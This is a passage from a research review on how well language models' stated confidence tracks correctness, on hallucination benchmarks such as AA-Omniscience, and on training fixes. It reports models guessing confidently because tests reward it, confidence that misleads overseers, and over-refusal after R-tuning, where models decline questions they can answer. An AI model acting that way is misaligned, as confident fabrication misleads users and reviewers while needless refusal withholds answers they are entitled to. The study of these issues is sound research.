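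She and her colleagues read the scores below 0.5 as a sign that higher confidence went with wrong answers. The evidence for this is weak, because only about 30 of the 200 answers were right, and a signal unrelated to correctness would score at least this far from 0.5 about 6% of the time. The first three signals are also versions of the same measurement, so their agreement adds little evidence. On the full set of 500, the paper gives the margin's AUROC as 0.506 in one table and 0.45 in another, and neither is clearly different from chance.

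None of five corrections to the margin helped, and the best reached 0.507. One reversed the ranking, and another gave more weight to questions resembling the licensing exam. Like the relabelling described earlier, such corrections cannot add information that the signal lacks.

### The effect on retrieval

On the 200 specialist questions, retrieving documents when confidence was low gave at most 19.0% right answers, whichever confidence signal was used. Always retrieving did clearly better, at 27.0%. Retrieving at random gave 19.4%, but this is hard to compare with the confidence-based results because the paper does not report how often each method retrieved documents.

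Poor discrimination explains only a small part of that advantage. On the full 500 questions, the model initially got 74 right, and retrieval corrected another 66. With a perfect confidence signal, the system would have kept the 74 right answers and retrieved documents only for the wrong ones, giving 140 right answers, or 28%. That is about two percentage points more than the 26% from always retrieving, with 74 fewer searches.

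The larger loss came from confidence staying too high. A model that gave every specialist answer 15% confidence would also have an AUROC of 0.5, but any sensible threshold would have triggered retrieval every time. The paper describes signals with a high AUROC as "well calibrated", which obscures this difference, and it does not report calibration error.

Its advice to retrieve by default on untested subjects is sound for this model and these documents, but the size of the benefit may differ in other systems. The documents came from training material for the licensing exam, and the published counts of answers that retrieval corrected or made wrong do not exactly match the changes in accuracy.

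### Whether lack of knowledge explains the fall

Random guessing among ten options would give 10% right answers, so a model that gets 14.8% right has little knowledge for its confidence to reflect. How well even a model with perfect insight into its own knowledge could separate its right answers from its wrong ones depends on the form that knowledge takes.

If the model knew some answers for certain and guessed the rest, it would have known about 5% of the answers, accounting for 27 of the 74 it got right. An ideal self-monitor would give those 27 full confidence and reach an AUROC of about 0.68. But if the model had a little evidence on every question, an ideal self-monitor would reach only about 0.55. With so few right answers, the observed 0.506 is compatible with the second case, so it does not show that the model monitors itself badly.

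The researchers also tested stated confidence in five larger models, using 200 questions from each test. These models knew more, so lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation for any failure of their confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. Each cell gives the share of right answers, then the AUROC.

| Model | Licensing exam | Health and biology | Specialist medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
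| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5%, 0.869 | 93.5%, 0.649 | 57.5%, 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0%, 0.842 | 93.0%, 0.627 | 45.0%, 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0%, 0.542 | 90.0%, 0.485 | 41.0%, 0.408 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0%, 0.815 | 88.0%, 0.674 | 31.0%, 0.532 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0%, 0.461 | 92.0%, 0.529 | 30.5%, 0.493 |

Qwen3.7-Plus is the most informative case. It got 57.5% of the specialist questions right, far more than guessing could explain, but its AUROC was only 0.614. If it knew some answers outright and guessed the rest, perfect judgment of its own knowledge could have given an AUROC of about 0.96. The best possible AUROC would be roughly 0.7 if it instead had similar partial evidence on every question. Lack of knowledge alone therefore probably does not explain the low score. A confidence scale with few points may have lowered it further by creating ties.

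The low score also does not look specific to the edge of the model's knowledge. Qwen3.7-Plus's confidence scored only 0.649 on the health and biology questions, although the model got 93.5% of them right. That score is imprecise because it rests on 13 errors, but it doesn't suggest that confidence worked much better on the easier subject. Something about the model's ratings or the questions may have lowered both scores.

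She and her colleagues say all five models show the pattern they found in the first model. The table supports this for at most three of them. On the licensing exam, the confidence of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 was already close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and Kimi's AUROC was slightly higher on the specialist test. The paper gives no retrieval results for these five models, so it shows the effect on retrieval only for Qwen2.5-32B.

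### Better results on general knowledge

In studies of general-knowledge questions, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better. *Why Don't You Know?* compared 16 ways of measuring confidence on 539 clear questions with one right answer each. On average across five models, every method worked better on these questions than when the researchers introduced several possible answers or ambiguous wording.

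The table shows AUROCs on the clear questions for stated confidence and for semantic density, which combines token probabilities with agreement in meaning among sampled answers.

| Model | Right | Stated confidence | Semantic density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.7% | 0.793 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 0.691 | 0.872 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.0% | 0.723 | 0.799 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.5% | 0.819 | 0.882 |
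| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 0.921 | 0.794 |

These results can be consistent with the medical study, even though confidence worked best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty, because the models knew most of the answers. The test shows that confidence can separate facts a model knows from facts it does not, much as the two-level signal separated familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Whether confidence can pick out the right answers among questions the model mostly gets wrong is not clear from this test.

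The choice of signal made a large difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence scored 0.691 and semantic density 0.872 on the same answers, so using stated confidence alone would have missed much of the available information. For GPT-4.1, stated confidence was better by a wide margin, although its score depends on only 28 errors.

Stated confidence scored lower for two newer models than for GPT-4.1. On a related measure, where 0 means random ranking and 1 means perfect ranking, it scored 0.625 for GPT-5.4 and 0.478 for GPT-5.6, compared with 0.855 for GPT-4.1.

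Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found even higher AUROCs on a small set of trivia questions. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and dropped one with a disputed answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet.

The two models made only nine and eight errors, so these scores are fragile. If one of DeepSeek's nine errors had received the highest confidence instead of the lowest, its AUROC would have fallen by about 0.1. The scores also varied with the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked Sonnet to judge its finished answers, three prompts that meant the same thing gave AUROCs of 0.959, 0.927 and 0.909.

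Marking errors could also have changed the result. The automatic marker marked four correct answers from DeepSeek and three from Sonnet as wrong, and Meyer and colleagues corrected these marks by hand. They checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers marked as correct would still be counted as correct.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

In the trivia study, agreement among samples was much worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement with three further answers to each question gave an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three further answers repeated the mistake. In one of these cases the model named the wrong boxer, and another concerned the origin of the ambulance.

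Agreement among repeated samples measures how strongly a model favours one answer, whether or not that answer is true. Suppose a model repeats a misconception 95% of the time on one question and guesses evenly among five names on another. If its first answer is the misconception, three more samples will all match it about 86% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a guessed name. Checking agreement would therefore usually catch the guess but mistake the misconception for knowledge. Taking thirty samples would estimate the 95% more precisely but would not show that the answer is false.

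Even a right answer with full agreement only ties with an error that the model repeats every time, so such errors limit how well agreement can rank answers. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors every time, so its AUROC for agreement could not have exceeded 0.78. The observed value, 0.765, was close to that limit.

DeepSeek's stated confidence must have been lower for at least some of these repeated errors, or its AUROC could not have reached 0.956. A model may therefore give the same wrong answer every time and still report some doubt about it. Averaging the two signals raised DeepSeek's AUROC to 0.973 but lowered Sonnet's to 0.926. Both changes were small enough that they could be due to chance.

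In the medical study, She and colleagues likewise attribute agreement's poor performance to the model repeating the same wrong option. This is plausible, but the AUROC of 0.522 shows only that the model repeated its wrong answers about as consistently as its right ones. It could have been consistent on both or inconsistent on both, and the paper does not report for how many questions the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

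Rewording the question may expose some answers that depend on a particular phrase. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) stated each fact in five ways and combined the model's probabilities with its agreement across the versions. This reduced the calibration error of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from 0.193 to 0.053. However, the paper did not measure whether right answers received higher confidence than wrong ones. Rewording also cannot expose a wrong answer that the model gives under every wording.

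### Higher confidence in made-up answers

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36 in four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters). An AUROC below 0.5 means the models tended to state more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, so their confidence would mislead an overseer who relied on it.

The test had 200 questions. Half had real answers, including 20 about true but surprising facts, such as wombats' cube-shaped droppings. The other half had no answer the model could know. These questions were about invented people, papers, citations and historical events, or about private matters and the future.

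A test of a model's confidence can measure whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, or whether it is higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. A model might correctly reply, with high confidence, that an invented treaty never existed. That confidence is appropriate, but it would count against the model if the test used only the second measure.

The paper's method section describes the comparison between answerable and unanswerable questions, but it gives no table or procedure for the figures of 0.28 to 0.36, so it is unclear whether they come from that comparison. If they do, some of the apparent inversion could come from models confidently and correctly rejecting false questions.

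A lack of knowledge may still raise a model's confidence on some questions. A model asked about an invented medical syndrome with a plausible name may draw on general medical knowledge, much as people claimed to know invented financial terms. But the test combines questions about common facts with trick questions, and leaves out the ordinary case in which a fact exists and the model has not learned it. Mason and Anand also report that models were less certain about private matters and future events, so even in their results a lack of knowledge did not always raise confidence.

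The researchers also tested entropy averaged over the tokens of each answer. It separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.757 in the small models and 0.65 to 0.88 in five others, some much larger. For fabricated citations the signal reversed, because the models wrote familiar-looking references fluently. The researchers did not report stated confidence for the five additional models, so there is no evidence that its inversion extends to them.

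The paper includes a valid proof that a fixed model cannot reliably answer a question about a study by a certain Dr Yamamoto in a world where he published it and decline in a world where no such person exists. The model sees only the question, so it must behave identically in both worlds. In practice, a model trained in a world with a well-known Dr Yamamoto would have seen different text and could respond differently, so the proof applies only when training left no trace of which world is real. Even then, it implies that confidence is uninformative, not that it is higher for false answers.

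### When the question lacks the information

Some questions leave out an essential detail, so even a knowledgeable model cannot answer them, and its confidence can reflect this poorly. *Why Don't You Know?* created ambiguous questions by removing a key detail from each clear one, such as the name of the region it referred to, and counted any definite answer to them as wrong. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.921 on the clear questions alone, but 0.662 on the clear and ambiguous questions combined. These figures imply an AUROC of only about 0.65 for separating its right answers to clear questions from its answers to ambiguous ones. The AUROC for Qwen-2.5-14B fell much less, from 0.793 to 0.773.

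In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right option in each of 500 multiple-choice medical questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Five models chose this option only 16% to 38% of the time. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69 and GPT-4o's from 0.91 to 0.86, but two small open models became slightly more confident, averaging 0.97 and nearly 1.

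These averages suggest that GPT-5 detected that something was wrong more often than the small models did. But the averages combine confidence in wrong answers with confidence in choosing the new option, and the paper gives no AUROC. The results for one small model, LLaMA-3-8B, also contain an error, since they show a higher rate of highly confident wrong answers (82.8%) than of all wrong answers (79.8%).

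The experiment also left the medical information in each case description complete and removed only the right option. A model that knew the right diagnosis would have found it missing from the list. "None of the above" would have been a fairer choice than "insufficient information", which did not describe the problem accurately.

In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the questions intact and added warnings that some details might be missing. They criticise the models for hardly lowering their confidence, but accuracy hardly changed either. GPT-5 got 82.8% right without a warning and 83.6% with the strongest one, so a large fall in its confidence would have made its calibration worse.

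In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) also found that models had trouble adjusting their confidence, recognising the limits of their knowledge and identifying questions with too little information. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) argues that a model can do well at one of these tasks without doing well at the others. GPT-5's results support this. When the right option was missing, it chose the "insufficient information" option about half as often as GPT-4o but gave fewer than half as many wrong answers with high confidence.

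### Why the results differ

The studies differ most in how much their questions vary in difficulty. General-knowledge tests mix famous facts with obscure ones, and a model's errors tend to fall among the obscure ones, so a signal that detects familiarity can separate right answers from wrong ones well. Specialist medical questions are probably all similarly difficult for a model, so such a signal is less useful there.

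When people are guessing, they have similar confidence in their right and wrong answers. As questions get easier, their confidence usually rises in right answers and falls in wrong ones. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* found this pattern in people but not in GPT-4, an older model. Without this pattern, a model's confidence may not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even on questions where the model has useful knowledge. Qwen3.7-Plus's medical results would fit that explanation.

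People's confidence is also a poor guide when they lack useful information. In one experiment in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people and models answered factual questions from unpublished datasets, so nobody could look up the answers. For both groups, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. A near-chance score on such questions is therefore not evidence of a defect specific to language models.

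The question format also affects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On a ten-option test, some guesses will be right by luck, and confidence cannot distinguish them from wrong guesses. On an open question about an obscure person, a guess will almost never be right, so confidence mainly has to separate facts the model knows from facts it doesn't. High AUROCs are therefore easier to achieve on trivia than on multiple-choice tests, even for a model that is equally good at judging what it knows on both.

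Differences between signals explain some of the remaining disagreement, although all five signals failed on the specialist medical questions.

The high scores on trivia are thus compatible with near-chance scores on specialist medicine. The trivia scores show that confidence can often warn a user that a question lies outside a model's knowledge. None of these studies selected questions that a model had usually missed on earlier attempts and then checked whether its confidence on a new attempt separated right answers from wrong ones. The specialist test comes closest, but it grouped questions by subject rather than by what each model knew, so its scores still mix questions the model could answer with ones it could only guess at.

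## Why models answer instead of saying "I don't know"

A model may give an answer even when its confidence is low, as when one gave 1704 as the year Spanish Town became capital, with a confidence of 0.05. If nobody reads the confidence, the only protection against such errors is for the model to decline to answer. Models differ greatly in how often they decline, and much of the difference seems to come from how developers train them.

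### How often models decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of obscure factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test, also called AA-Omniscience, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The model cannot search for the answer. The prompt includes instructions to answer only if confident and to treat declining as better than being wrong.

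A second model then marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. For the coke question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If *c*, *i*, *p* and *a* are the numbers of correct, incorrect, partly correct and unattempted replies, the test gives two main results:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

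The score is right answers minus wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

Version 1.1 replaced the original test in October 2026. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, then added new ones, for a total of 3,000. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable, although Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that models scored only about 2 points lower on average on the new one. The table shows results for four models on the original test and two on version 1.1. The version 1.1 results come from Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as it stood in early December 2026.

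| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 1.1 | 45–65% | about 2% | 4% | 64 or less |

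The shares of wrong answers, Fable's hallucination rate, and the scores of GPT-5 and Haiku are calculated from the published figures. The range for Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model that only selected users can try, combines two limits. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) places it among models that get at least 45% right. Its score also cannot be above 64, the third-highest on the page, so with so few errors it got at most about 65% right.

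The best score rose from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, mostly because models know more. But when the two newest models in the table don't give the right answer, Fable gives a wrong one more than half the time, while Gemini almost always declines or gives a partial answer.

### What a low hallucination rate shows

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not get right. Voss reports that Gemini "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but Gemini gave wrong answers to no more than about 2.3% of all questions. The gap is larger for Fable, which has a hallucination rate of 57% but gave wrong answers to 12% of all questions.

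The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Out of 1,000 questions, Fable would get about 790 right and 120 wrong, and would decline or partly answer the other 90. If it learned 50 of those 90 answers and nothing else changed, it would still make 120 errors, but the number of questions it didn't get fully right would fall from 210 to 160. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise from 57% to 75%. Artificial Analysis's main index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so Fable's total would fall by about 0.4 points.

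A low rate also doesn't prove that a model can tell which questions it can't answer. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero. Its score is also zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original test. A model that declines at random can also have a low rate. Suppose it could answer half of 1,000 questions correctly but declines 900 of them at random. It will get about 50 right and 50 wrong, so its rate will be about 5%, or 50 of the 950 questions it didn't answer correctly.

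This may matter for LFM3-1.7B, which has the third-lowest rate on the results page, 8%. Its name suggests a very small model, and small models tend to know fewer answers. If it knows very few, its low rate mainly means that it declines nearly every question.

Gemini must be declining mainly the questions it would have gotten wrong. At least 95% of its definite answers were right. If it had declined at random, it would have scored about as well by answering every question, but the highest accuracy on the page is 79%. Gemini could still be withholding many right answers, since the test does not make models answer the questions they decline. Asking for a best guess on those questions would show how many right answers a model withholds.

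Nearly all the questions in AA-Omniscience have an answer that a better-informed model could give. Other tests use questions with no right answer. Mason and Anand ask about invented people and papers, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues remove the right option from medical questions. A model that always declines gets a perfect score on such a test unless the test also includes questions the model can answer. Artificial Analysis has also taken multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which do have answers, and added an option to decline.

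### Why learning from text produces false facts

A model's training starts with predicting a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this stage produces false statements even if the text contains none. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, where half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can do the easier task, if we count a statement as judged true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that often misjudges statements must therefore also write false ones:

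$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misjudgement rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |*V*| is the number of true statements and |*E*| the number of plausible false ones. The term δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and it should be small after this stage of training.

For example, each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. If the training text never mentions a group of people's birthdays, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, so its misjudgement rate will be close to one half. Under the formula, its error rate when it states a birthday is then close to 100%.

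Researchers can estimate the number of such gaps from the training text. If many facts of a certain kind appear exactly once, many others probably never appear. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model at this stage will give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The result applies to facts that a model cannot work out from a pattern.

A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict ordinary text poorly. Text contains expressions of doubt, but learning to imitate them does not teach a model to use them when it lacks knowledge. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on only Classical Chinese. They gave it 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented events, and 92 that attached an invented action to a real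 person, such as a famous poet demonstrating the art of flying.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability. It averaged 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixtures, so the model responded differently to false history. But phrases of doubt, such as "this foolish minister does not know", were less common in its replies to unfamiliar kinds of prompt (3.5%) than in its replies to familiar ones (8.3%). In the old texts, such phrases are often a courtesy before a confident answer, and the model seems to have copied that convention.

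Chen and colleagues call the difference between 8.3% and 3.5% only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. Perplexity is also an imperfect sign of missing knowledge, since a flying poet would be unexpected even to a model with little knowledge of history. But expressions of doubt were no more common for unfamiliar subjects in any of the eight small models they tested, in Chinese, English and Japanese. These results support the view that saying "I don't know" at the right time requires further training.

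### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists after further training because most tests reward it. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance *c* of being right earns *c* points on average, while declining earns none, so a model scores best on average by always guessing.

On a test that gives one point per correct answer and nothing otherwise, a model that knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and declines the other 40 scores 60. A second model with the same knowledge guesses on the other 40 and gets 8 right, so it scores 68, despite giving 32 wrong answers. Developers who want the highest score will prefer the second model. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for declining. The tenth, which marks answers from 1 to 10,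 can give "I don't know" some credit, but possibly less than it gives a reasonable answer that includes false statements.

Subtracting points for wrong answers changes the incentive. With a penalty of λ points, answering is worthwhile only if *c* is above λ/(1 + λ), as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with changing penalties. A test designer can work backwards from the confidence threshold *t* above which models should answer. Setting *t* = λ/(1 + λ) and solving for λ gives

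$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 90% therefore needs a penalty of 9. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, and a model that is exactly 75% sure can expect 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 points from answering, the same as from declining. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

Kalai and colleagues want every question to state the penalty for errors and how confident a model should be before answering. Otherwise, one model can outscore another just because its level of caution happens to suit the unstated rule. AA-Omniscience, for example, subtracts one point for each error, so models do best by answering whenever they are more than 50% sure, but they are only told to answer if they are "confident". A model that takes this to mean 80% will miss points by declining questions it should answer.

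The choice between Fable and Gemini also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Per 1,000 questions, Fable gives about 790 right answers and 120 wrong ones. Gemini's results could range from 450 right and 23 wrong to 650 right and 15 wrong. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less harm than 1.3 right answers do good, and Gemini is better if a wrong answer does more harm than 3.5 right answers do good. Between these values, the choice depends on Gemini's exact accuracy.

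Guessing is not always harmful. Artificial Analysis' launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), contrasts factual questions with programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks for a fact they cannot check gets no warning if the answer is wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises scores on most tests, but they do not measure how much this has affected actual models. After Artificial Analysis began penalising wrong answers in November 2025, the lowest hallucination rate fell from 26% to 4% in about a year, which fits their explanation. But many other things about the models changed in that time, and Fable's high rate shows that developers can still build the best-scoring model without teaching it to decline often. Stating a penalty in the prompt is probably not enough, since Wang and colleagues'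 models almost never declined however large the penalty was. The incentive will probably have to be applied in training to work.

### What later training does to confidence

After the first stage, developers usually train models to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training and less so afterwards, even when their accuracy improves. Their evidence is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. They found no calibration results in the published reports on nine more recent models or model families, so it is hard to tell how far this applies to newer models.

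Models may answer instead of saying "I don't know" partly because people prefer answers without hedges. Chen and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that the preference data used to train models is biased against hedged text. A model trained on such data learns to leave out hedges, even when they are justified.

Developers also use reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. In a common version, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* and tested it on problems from a mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its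 overconfidence, measured by a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence is higher than accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Overconfidence rose modestly, but the standard deviation of confidence fell from about 8 percentage points to about 3. This leaves less room for confidence to differ between right and wrong answers.

The same incentive to guess can explain why a model appears more certain than it should. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If the model gives each answer in proportion to its chance, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time, so training favours doing that. Its token probability for that answer then approaches 100% and repeated samples all agree, so neither signal shows any doubt, although the answer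 is still only 60% likely to be right.

Ma and colleagues argue that training pushes a model towards near-certainty on the problems it practises. They expect a new problem that looks similar to produce similar certainty, even if the method the model learned gives the wrong answer there. This part of their argument is theoretical, and all their measurements come from one model and one set of competition problems. But it suggests that the harm may be greatest just outside the subjects a model has practised.

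### Rewards for accurate confidence

One remedy is to have the model state its confidence and to include that number in the reward. Damani and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind, called RLCR, which Ma and colleagues describe and test. It adds a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result. If *R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, a simple reward of this kind is

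$$\text{reward} = R - (q - R)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 30% confidence earns −0.09. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. That average is then *p*², so answers that are more likely to be right still earn more.

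However, *p*² is never negative, so if declining earns zero, a model that reports its confidence honestly loses nothing by answering, even when it knows almost nothing. This reward can therefore teach a model to write "5%" beside a guess, but it doesn't encourage the model to withhold the guess. To have such guesses withheld, developers would also have to penalise wrong answers regardless of the stated confidence, or use a program to remove answers whose confidence is below a threshold.

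In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR made Qwen3-8B much better calibrated than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but also made the model less accurate. They argue that calibration and accuracy conflict when a model is overconfident. The responses that express the most confidence also tend to be right more often, so making them less likely lowers both confidence and accuracy.

Their own method trains correctness and calibration separately. The model writes its solution and then its confidence, and the reward for correctness affects only how it writes the first, while the reward for calibration affects only the second. They also make the target for confidence less noisy by combining each solution's result with the share of correct solutions in its group. If two of eight solutions are right, that share is 25%, which measures how well the model can do the problem better than a single right or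 wrong result does.

Across five sets of mathematics problems, this method reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and improved accuracy as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did. The reported 11.8% improvement in accuracy could account for at most about 0.12 of that reduction, so most of it must come from changes in the model's confidence.

These tests covered mathematics and programming, where a model can work out an answer and sometimes notice errors in its reasoning. They did not include obscure facts the model might never have learned, so they do not show whether the improvement would extend to such facts.

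Chen and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 in 2022 to state its confidence, and that it stayed moderately well calibrated on questions that differed from those in its training. Lin and colleagues thought this was possible because the model already had an internal signal of uncertainty, which the training taught it to express. But in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment, models' estimates of whether they would succeed were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

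Both results make sense if training teaches a model to put an existing signal into words. The skill will then carry over to any question where the signal is still informative, such as one about a name the model has rarely seen. It will not help where the signal is misleading, for example when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact asked about. If the model has instead learned only which topics in its training questions it tends to fail at, it will be no better prepared for new topics.

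### Training on "I don't know"

A more direct remedy is to teach the model when to decline. The R-tuning method first tests a model on many questions to find those it cannot answer, then trains it to reply "I don't know" to those and to answer the others.

Which questions to train on depends on what the particular model knows. If developers train a model to give correct answers to questions it cannot answer, they may teach it to answer without knowing. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that training on new facts at first reduced a model's false answers but later increased them.

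R-tuning can also make a model decline too much. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured both proper and excessive refusal in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, using models of about 7 billion parameters. They asked each question 16 times to see whether the model reliably knew the answer, then sorted the questions into those it should answer and those it should decline. The proper refusal rate is the share of questions the model declines among those it should decline, and the over-refusal rate is the share it declines among those it should answer. A model that declines everything would look good on hallucination rate alone, but reporting both refusal rates exposes the problem because it scores 100% on each.

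When the researchers gave the models documents to read with each question, R-tuning increased over-refusal, while in-context fine-tuning reduced it. In-context fine-tuning uses training examples that include both relevant and irrelevant documents. It trains the model to answer if either its own knowledge or the documents provide the answer, and to decline otherwise.

The difference is likely because R-tuning trains a model to connect certain questions with "I don't know", while in-context fine-tuning varies the available information and so trains the model to check what is available. But Zhou and colleagues found that better refusals did not necessarily lead to better calibration or more correct answers. Their tests also used ordinary factual questions, some from the same collections as the training questions, so they are weak evidence about subjects that the training left out.

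Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, which suggests how this kind of training could carry over to new questions. A model with this default will also decline questions about unknown names that never appeared in its training, though a familiar name can still mislead it, as Andrej Karpathy's did.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

Retrieval is the only one of these remedies that can give a model facts its training never included. It works best when the search finds a document with the answer. In their English test, Zhou and colleagues measured the models' confidence as the agreement among 16 samples and evaluated it with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score was 0.127 without documents and 0.026 when one of ten documents was relevant.

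Part of that improvement comes from higher accuracy. A model that is right 98% of the time and reports 98% confidence has a Brier score of about 0.02, while one that is right half the time and reports 50% has a score of 0.25, although both are perfectly calibrated. So the lower score shows that the models' confidence moved closer to the actual results, but not that the models got better at recognising what they don't know.

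For an obscure subject, the more important case is a search that finds nothing useful. With ten irrelevant documents, the Brier score rose to 0.192, worse than with no documents. The models also declined to answer many questions they could answer without help, and became strongly overconfident on the ones they did answer. Their accuracy fell even on facts they reliably knew.

In the same test, by contrast, the Brier score for stated confidence with one of the prompts improved from 0.445 without documents to 0.139 with ten irrelevant ones. But these scores exclude questions the models declined to answer, so some of the improvement may come from the models declining the questions on which they would have been most overconfident.

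A model given retrieved documents has to assess whether they contain the fact, as well as whether it can recall the fact without them. Zhou and colleagues used the models' uncertainty with and without documents to decide whether to answer from the documents, answer from memory or decline. This improved overall answer quality, but Zhou and colleagues still describe measuring uncertainty in such systems as an open problem.

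Kalai and colleagues add that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. If a search fails and the test gives no points for "I don't know", a made-up answer still has a higher expected score. Developers who add search to a model still have to train it to decline to answer when the search finds nothing, and test whether it does so on questions it can't answer from its own knowledge or its documents.

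## Using a model's stated confidence to decide what humans check

A business that processes thousands of documents a day with a language model cannot have people check every result. A common approach is to send only the low-confidence outputs to a human reviewer. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes this for content moderation, where a model judges whether posts break a platform's rules. The system accepts a judgement if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person.

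The right threshold depends on the cost of a review, *R*, and the cost of an undetected error, *M*. If *c* is the probability that an output is right, and the reviewer catches every error, a review is worthwhile when

$$(1-c)\,M > R, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c < 1 - \frac{R}{M}$$

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $20, people should check every output with a confidence below 90%. In practice, a small change in the scores can greatly change how many outputs people must check, because models give many outputs nearly the same score. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) applied the 90% threshold to a Qwen model's answers to mathematics problems, and 73% of the answers passed. A recalibration then lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so none passed.

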